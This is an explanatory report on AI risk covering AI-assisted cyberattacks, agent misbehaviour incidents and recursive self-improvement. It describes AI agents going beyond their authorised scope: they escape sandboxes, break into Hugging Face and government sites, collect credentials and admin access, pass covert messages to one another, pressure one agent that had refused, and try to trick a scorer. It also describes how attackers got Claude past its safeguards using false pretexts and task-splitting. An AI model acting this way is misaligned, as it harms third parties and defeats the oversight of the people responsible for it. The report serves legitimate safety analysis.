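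These results are impressive, but they cover only one browser and one operating system, not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI was judging its own product. OpenAI might benefit from the publicity, although the designation also delayed parts of the release and limited what most customers could do with the model. UK AISI's test three months later is better evidence for the second condition, because a government body ran it and the model had to devise the attack itself. The test's main weakness is that nobody was defending the target.

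### The GTG-1002 spying campaign

Real attackers were already using AI before any of these models existed. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

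Claude is supposed to refuse such work. The attackers told it that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing a client's defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. They relied mostly on freely available security tools, which Claude operated.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, which a human operator then reviewed and approved in two to ten minutes. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take.

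Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic called these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security specialists doubted that AI had done so much, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group found it hard to believe that attackers could get such obedient help from models that often refuse or mislead everyone else. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that would let outsiders check its account.

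The percentage is hard to interpret. Hackers have long used programs that scan thousands of computers automatically, so a machine could do most of the work in an attack well before language models existed. The more important change is that Claude chose many of the intermediate steps. But people still made the decisions that mattered most, and an attack in which AI does 90% of the work may still fail if no person does the rest.

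AI-assisted attacks seem to have become more common since then. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise might come from victims becoming better at recognising AI or more willing to report it. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real organisations during tests by their developers, without any attacker directing them.

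### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

A model that can find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the company that wrote the software. The company has the advantages of having the source code and being able to search for flaws before it releases the program. If it fixes everything the best available model can find, an attacker with the same model will have little left to discover. AI developers can also give defenders early access, as OpenAI did by limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before expanding access for defensive work.

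AI can also help defenders during an attack by reading activity logs far faster than people can. Anthropic used Claude heavily to analyse the evidence on GTG-1002.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the fix. An organisation may need to test an update first, or wait until it can safely restart the system. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days, which many will find difficult. Some older equipment in power stations and factories is hard to update or can't support modern protections, as ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports.

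Many attackers don't need a new software flaw, and better software won't stop someone from using a stolen password. The same article cites NCSC figures showing that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts.

Developers' safeguards give defenders some extra time. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its rules on hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could keep trying, but OpenAI also monitors its users and can ban them.

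These controls don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

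The estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, released in June. It matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the longer ranges. UK AISI warned that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. Haigh estimates that open-weight models will become able to solve a network like Zero Energy during 2027.

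Cost is unlikely to deter many attackers. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which didn't get as far.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will probably depend on the organisation. A large browser maker can search its code with the best models and send a fix to hundreds of millions of people within days, so AI may well make its software safer. A small water company may depend on twenty-year-old equipment and one overworked technician. At companies like that, AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders over the next few years, even if widely used software eventually becomes much harder to break into.

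### From a break-in to a catastrophe

To cause a catastrophe, a hacking attack would have to shut down something that many people need to stay alive, and keep it shut down. Most successful attacks don't do this, even when they are expensive. A power cut lasting several weeks across a large region could be catastrophic, because water pumps, hospitals, heating and food supplies all depend on electricity. A long failure of water treatment in several cities could be too.

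A short blackout is much less dangerous than a long one. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. To cause a much longer blackout, attackers would probably have to destroy machinery that takes months to replace, or keep breaking back in as fast as engineers repaired the damage. They would also have to do this at many sites with different equipment.

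The closest test to this is Cooling Tower, in which UK AISI simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer that runs physical machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The newer Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, with no defenders present. This is some evidence that AI can reach the controls of a physical system, but it doesn't show that AI could cause lasting damage to a real one.

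Recent attacks have come closer to essential services. In late 2026 hackers attacked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and some of its services were still offline a week later. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack "AI-enabled", a term that could cover anything from an AI-written email to an attack that an agent carried out alone. Losing welfare services for a week can cause real hardship, but that is far less severe than mass deaths.

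The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states such as Russia or China. But its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. States already have skilled hackers, and presumably hold back from causing mass deaths partly because they fear retaliation. AI might make more difference to a group that wants a catastrophe but lacks the skill to cause one.

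Differences between sites offer less protection if they all depend on the same technology. The US National Security Agency warned in December that discoveries by leading AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information. A serious weakness in a widely used form of encryption could expose banks, governments and infrastructure at once, and replacing that encryption everywhere could take years.

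An AI system trying to escape human control would only need to copy itself onto computers that its developer couldn't reach, not cut off anyone's electricity. An AI agent that works for a company may already have access to the company's internal network, so the router mistake in Zero Energy matters less for this scenario. The absence of defenders matters more, because a system that set off an alarm might not get a second attempt.

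## What happened when AI agents entered real systems without permission?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI has paused training twice since the attack. Anthropic's models have also broken into real organisations during tests.

Some people see these incidents as small examples of the loss of control that Bostrom and Carlsmith described. Others blame badly designed tests, in which developers switched off safeguards and gave agents goals that encouraged the behaviour.

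### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are closed-off virtual computers, and were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

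About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI's technical report describes warning signs from May onwards. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours around that time. A month later, agents gained administrator access to the service. A security alert the next day led staff to the ExploitGym test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it.

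On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash didn't realise how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

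The attack then unfolded over six days:

- **8 July:** Agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service. Within hours, more than 50 of them had posted over a thousand messages.
- **9 July:** One agent began assigning work to others, and eventually directed hundreds. Agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service.
- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, and shared them.
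- **11 July:** Agents obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server early in the morning and were running their own commands there by the afternoon. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in.
- **12 July:** Agents reached administrator-level access to several groups of servers, less than 13 hours after taking over the first one. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30, for reasons that remain unclear.
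- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also obtained login details for other services, including the company's internal messaging platform. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never went into use.

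Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and it reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

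Agents were meanwhile still active inside OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Unusual activity that day set off an alert. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and OpenAI publicly admitted its role the next day. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but it improved that monitoring using what it learned from this attack.

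### What were the agents trying to do?

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flags without using the specified flaws. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for ways to trick the scorer and hoped to find clues about it on Hugging Face's servers.

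METR concluded that this was their main motive, rather than stealing the answers. It looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, and 97 showed signs of interest in the scorer, while 89 were also looking for solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and they didn't need Hugging Face to do it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

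The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would be manipulating a real person. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting people to what was happening, but none of them tried.

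Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, mostly small tests of a way to fool the scorer. METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, though it couldn't rule out better-hidden attempts.

METR's findings warrant caution. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and was one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI also set the dates covered and could remove confidential information. The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

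Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was fairly cautiously exploring what it could do. This makes the attack less sinister, but an agent can take over someone else's servers without being hostile.

### Other incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package Claude Mythos 5 made ran on 15 systems. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

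OpenAI's agents also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two cases. In one, agents found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In the other, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. The AI evaluation organisation Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

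The incidents in Australia involved a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI admitted that models in training and testing had gained unintended access to Australian government sites, according to the-geek.ru's Russian-language report *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had not responded properly.

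Such disclosures are a poor guide to how common this behaviour is, because companies run enormous numbers of agents and publish mainly the cases that went wrong. UK AISI has provided a more useful figure. It recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with live internet access, or about 8%. There were 19 such actions in total, including one case in which an agent tried to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

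UK AISI has also tested for this behaviour in a simulation. It checked whether models would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside their task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's filters against hacking were off, so customers would be unlikely to see rates this high.

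### Loss of control or bad test design?

Much of the evidence from the Hugging Face attack supports blaming the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. OpenAI had built an unusually persistent model, given some agents enough computing power to run for days, and left them no good way to report a broken task. It had also trained the models to hack and to work together. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than 100-fold in some experiments.

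But the agents had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. The earliest incidents also had nothing to do with hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent tried to break out of its restrictions because it couldn't open some files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. A few days later, another was looking for a missing protein database. Missing files and broken links are common in ordinary work, so developers can't avoid the problem just by being more careful with hacking tests.

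Training also contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating or for getting into off-limits parts of its environment. Both became more common as one of its training runs went on. Most writers would call this misalignment, because the model learned to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. It had this tendency before the July test, although faulty tasks probably contributed in training too. OpenAI found that models probed their environment most when expected tools or internet access were missing or not working.

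The argument that this was a small loss of control rests mostly on what the agents did to reach an ordinary goal. They gathered passwords, internet access and administrator rights because these might be useful, often without a clear idea of how. Carlsmith had predicted that systems with many different goals would seek resources for this reason. METR found that 66 of the 100 agents it examined showed a general interest in shared infrastructure or login details. People also failed for days to restrain the agents. OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way round its restrictions.

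The incident still falls well short of Bostrom and Carlsmith's scenarios, in which AI systems seek lasting power and resist people who try to stop them. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some looked for other login details or waited, and METR did not report any attempt to prevent people from shutting them down. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and restricted access to the model.

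The attack is probably best described as a warning shot, a term both Carlsmith and OpenAI use. The two readings don't really conflict, because a loss of control would probably involve design mistakes too. People will make more design mistakes, and how dangerous each one is depends on what the system does when it finds it.

### What the incidents add to tests of ability

Tests on cyber ranges measure how well models can hack, but not how likely they are to do it. The incidents show that some current models will attack an off-limits network without being asked, even after writing that they shouldn't.

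They also show how much an agent's propensity to misbehave depends on its situation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority found the messages. But of the 533 that had been using them for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and it continued. If that agent had been tested on its own, it might have seemed fairly well behaved.

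A low rate can also be misleading when there are many agents. Suppose one agent in 20 would break into a system it shouldn't, and better instructions cut that to one in 2,000. A company that ran a million such agents would still expect about 500 break-ins.

This evidence can't be reduced to a single measure of how dangerous a model is. GPT-6 Astra's higher rate in UK AISI's simulation may partly reflect greater skill, since a less capable model might try the same attack and fail. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a simulation. Real incidents partly avoid this problem, but researchers can't repeat them under controlled conditions.

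### The pauses in training

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all work on the research model responsible for most of the attack, and on models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had moved resources to safety.

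Anthropic made a similar but narrower decision. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web got onto the real internet and used another company's chatbot. OpenAI had assumed the model couldn't do this, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

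A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This decision may matter more than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product over how the model tended to behave rather than a lack of ability.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said it had fixed these. It also said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while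 evading its monitoring, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Outsiders have only partly checked this. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of its monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

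Neither of OpenAI's pauses stopped development for long. By December, UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model OpenAI had shelved.

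## Can AI systems speed up the building of better AI?

AI companies test agents and also use them to help build their next models. Many people who worry about catastrophe rank the ability to do AI research above every other ability, because progress in it could improve all the others. If AI systems found a better way to train models, their developer could use it to produce better hackers, persuaders and planners.

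Faster AI research would also leave people less time to correct mistakes. OpenAI took more than two months to deal with the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a similar delay would be far more dangerous if a new generation of models arrived every few weeks.

An AI system that helps build its successor might pass on its flaws. A misaligned system could give the new model the same unintended aims, and the people checking the new model might be relying on the old one for help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems will matter much more if those systems can fully build their own successors.

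### From Good's idea to a formula

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that an explosion might not follow, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky had earlier argued, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that the key issue is the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or roughly how much more intelligence you get by using intelligence to improve itself.

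A simple formula expresses those returns as a single number, r. This is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort, counting all the work so far. A doubling of quality means that the same chips can do twice as much useful work. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that nobody adds any chips:

1. Software quality doubles, so research now goes twice as fast.
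2. The next doubling is harder, and takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is 2, for example, the next doubling needs about 1.41 times as much work as the last one, but research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 0.71 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

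| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, ... | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, ... | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, ... | About 1,000 years |

If r were 2, the doublings would shorten so quickly that any number of them would take less than 41 months in total. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Real capabilities can't become infinite, so r would have to fall eventually, and the important question is how far AI would advance before then.

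Values of r close to 1 have less dramatic effects. Ten doublings would take about six years if r were 1.2, and about 25 years if it were 0.8. But r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, not how fast it starts. If a huge number of AI researchers cut the first doubling to one month, an r of exactly 1 would still give a 1,000-fold improvement in ten months.

### What the formula leaves out

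The formula covers only the thinking part of research, but AI researchers also need a lot of computing power to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of its models. If the number of AI researchers doubled and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have half as much computing power for experiments. Nobody knows how far better ideas could make up for this. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it, but their results were inconclusive.

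Some discoveries may also be of little use without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that training methods had improved faster for very large models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements only help at a large scale. On fixed hardware, AI researchers might run out of improvements they could use. But people may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year, and might have found different ones otherwise.

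AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one almost free. The total cost only halves, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts" that fade unless AI starts to help with the other process too. Anthropic has already run into a version of this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, as Claude writes more code, the limit has become how quickly people can review it.

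A speedup might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a speedup across all tasks, and give software, games and mathematics as examples. Even a limited speedup would still be a concern, because the results of hacking are also easy to check.

The formula is too pessimistic in assuming fixed hardware. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and the world's AI computing power is already growing about 3.3-fold a year. This second loop is slower because it requires building factories and power stations and getting planning permission. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

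### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, which would put AI research on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, and AI companies' research staff and computing power for experiments have each grown about threefold a year, so the two rates are about equal.

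This estimate is very rough. Other estimates of the growth in efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled each year, those figures would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1. Research effort may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

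Even if r is 1, AI research isn't necessarily at the boundary today, because people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by the gain in AI capabilities from better algorithms and by the gain in research effort from better AI. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They conclude that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

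The current figure seems to be lower, at about 9% a point. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and Claude models had gained about 16 points since then. A gain of 15% a point, compounded, would have made researchers roughly ten times as productive over the same period.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, because people tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point. Coding is also only part of research, so research speeds up less than coding does.

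But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each extra point has probably been rising, so the latest models might be closer to the threshold than the average suggests. In a research note for METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

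### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying a problem to putting the solution into use. At AL4, called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

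Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work reached at least AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none reached AL5.

This is a rapid rise, but the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster. The real gain could be larger, since AI helps with most of the remaining work too, or smaller, since supervising Claude takes time. Anthropic also built the index from its own internal records and used its own models to rate them, so outsiders can't easily check it.

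In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Until June, the agents had worked less than the staff. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

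People still steer the agents. Over six months, they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it doesn't expect overall progress to increase as fast as measures such as agent workdays. Its researchers ran more experiments in August than in any earlier month on record, though they also had more computing power.

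Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied each researcher was getting at least twice as much done overall. He assumed that the newer code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

These disagreements matter because companies use such evidence to argue that their models are safe. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion about automated research inadequately supported. The staff survey Anthropic relied on had problems with its sample size and wording, and METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

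A better test is whether AI models themselves are improving faster. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports its tests of the model. A smaller speedup is still possible. The finding also fits Naam's doubts about the popular charts of AI progress. But the pace alone can't show how much AI is contributing, because new ideas may be getting harder to find at the same time. AI could be doing a lot of the research and only just offsetting that difficulty.

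### Research without a clear target

Many tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model. Choosing a good question, or noticing that an approach has failed, is harder to score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't look up the answer because it hadn't been published. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

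Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate funds for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one technical problem. Kirgis et al. had surveyed their colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

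The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after tests too small to show whether the ideas worked. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but chose its approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

They also made poor use of criticism. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which saw only the paper and never recommended acceptance. The reviewer raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

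This could change quickly. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use their judgements to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the study, had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects would be gradual, so the result supported a view they already held. Kirgis and colleagues released reviews and other records so that outsiders could check their work. When they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it failed in much the same ways.

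Both models are now behind the leading ones, and there is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

It is also unclear how much open-ended research AI progress requires. Developers might make a lot of progress by having agents improve thousands of things that a computer can measure. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may be very useful at first, but only because so much of the fruit is within its reach.

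METR tested how well AI agents do once people have already found the easy improvements. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. It then set six AI models to improve an already highly optimised version and let them spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that its agents beat a human baseline in the same contest, so the result may depend on how much computing power the agents get and where they start.

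### Warnings from inside and outside the industry

In September 2026 some of the people leading this research called for it to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and asked companies to slow down voluntarily. He also wanted mandatory safety rules.

Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax".

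Whether Amodei is right depends on what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR's note points out that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, which is plainly happening. Others use it only if AI needs no human help, or if progress keeps accelerating by itself. Anthropic's own index shows that AI still needs human help, and Cunningham and colleagues doubt that progress is accelerating by itself so far.

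Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 co-authors issued a separate warning in a paper that month. They cited extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, but described these as tentative.

Forecasts vary, partly because people are predicting different things. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a small METR study in 2025, experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would triple in speed by 2029. Clark's forecast could come true without that speedup, because an AI system might build its successor alone and still take as long as people do now if it had to wait for the same experiments.

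People already see only a small part of what AI research agents do. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent could take it and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged around 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to a person.

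AI could also speed up the research that makes AI safer. During a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research, and 12% of the computing power for research done by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will help solve alignment, but says it can't assume safety will keep pace.

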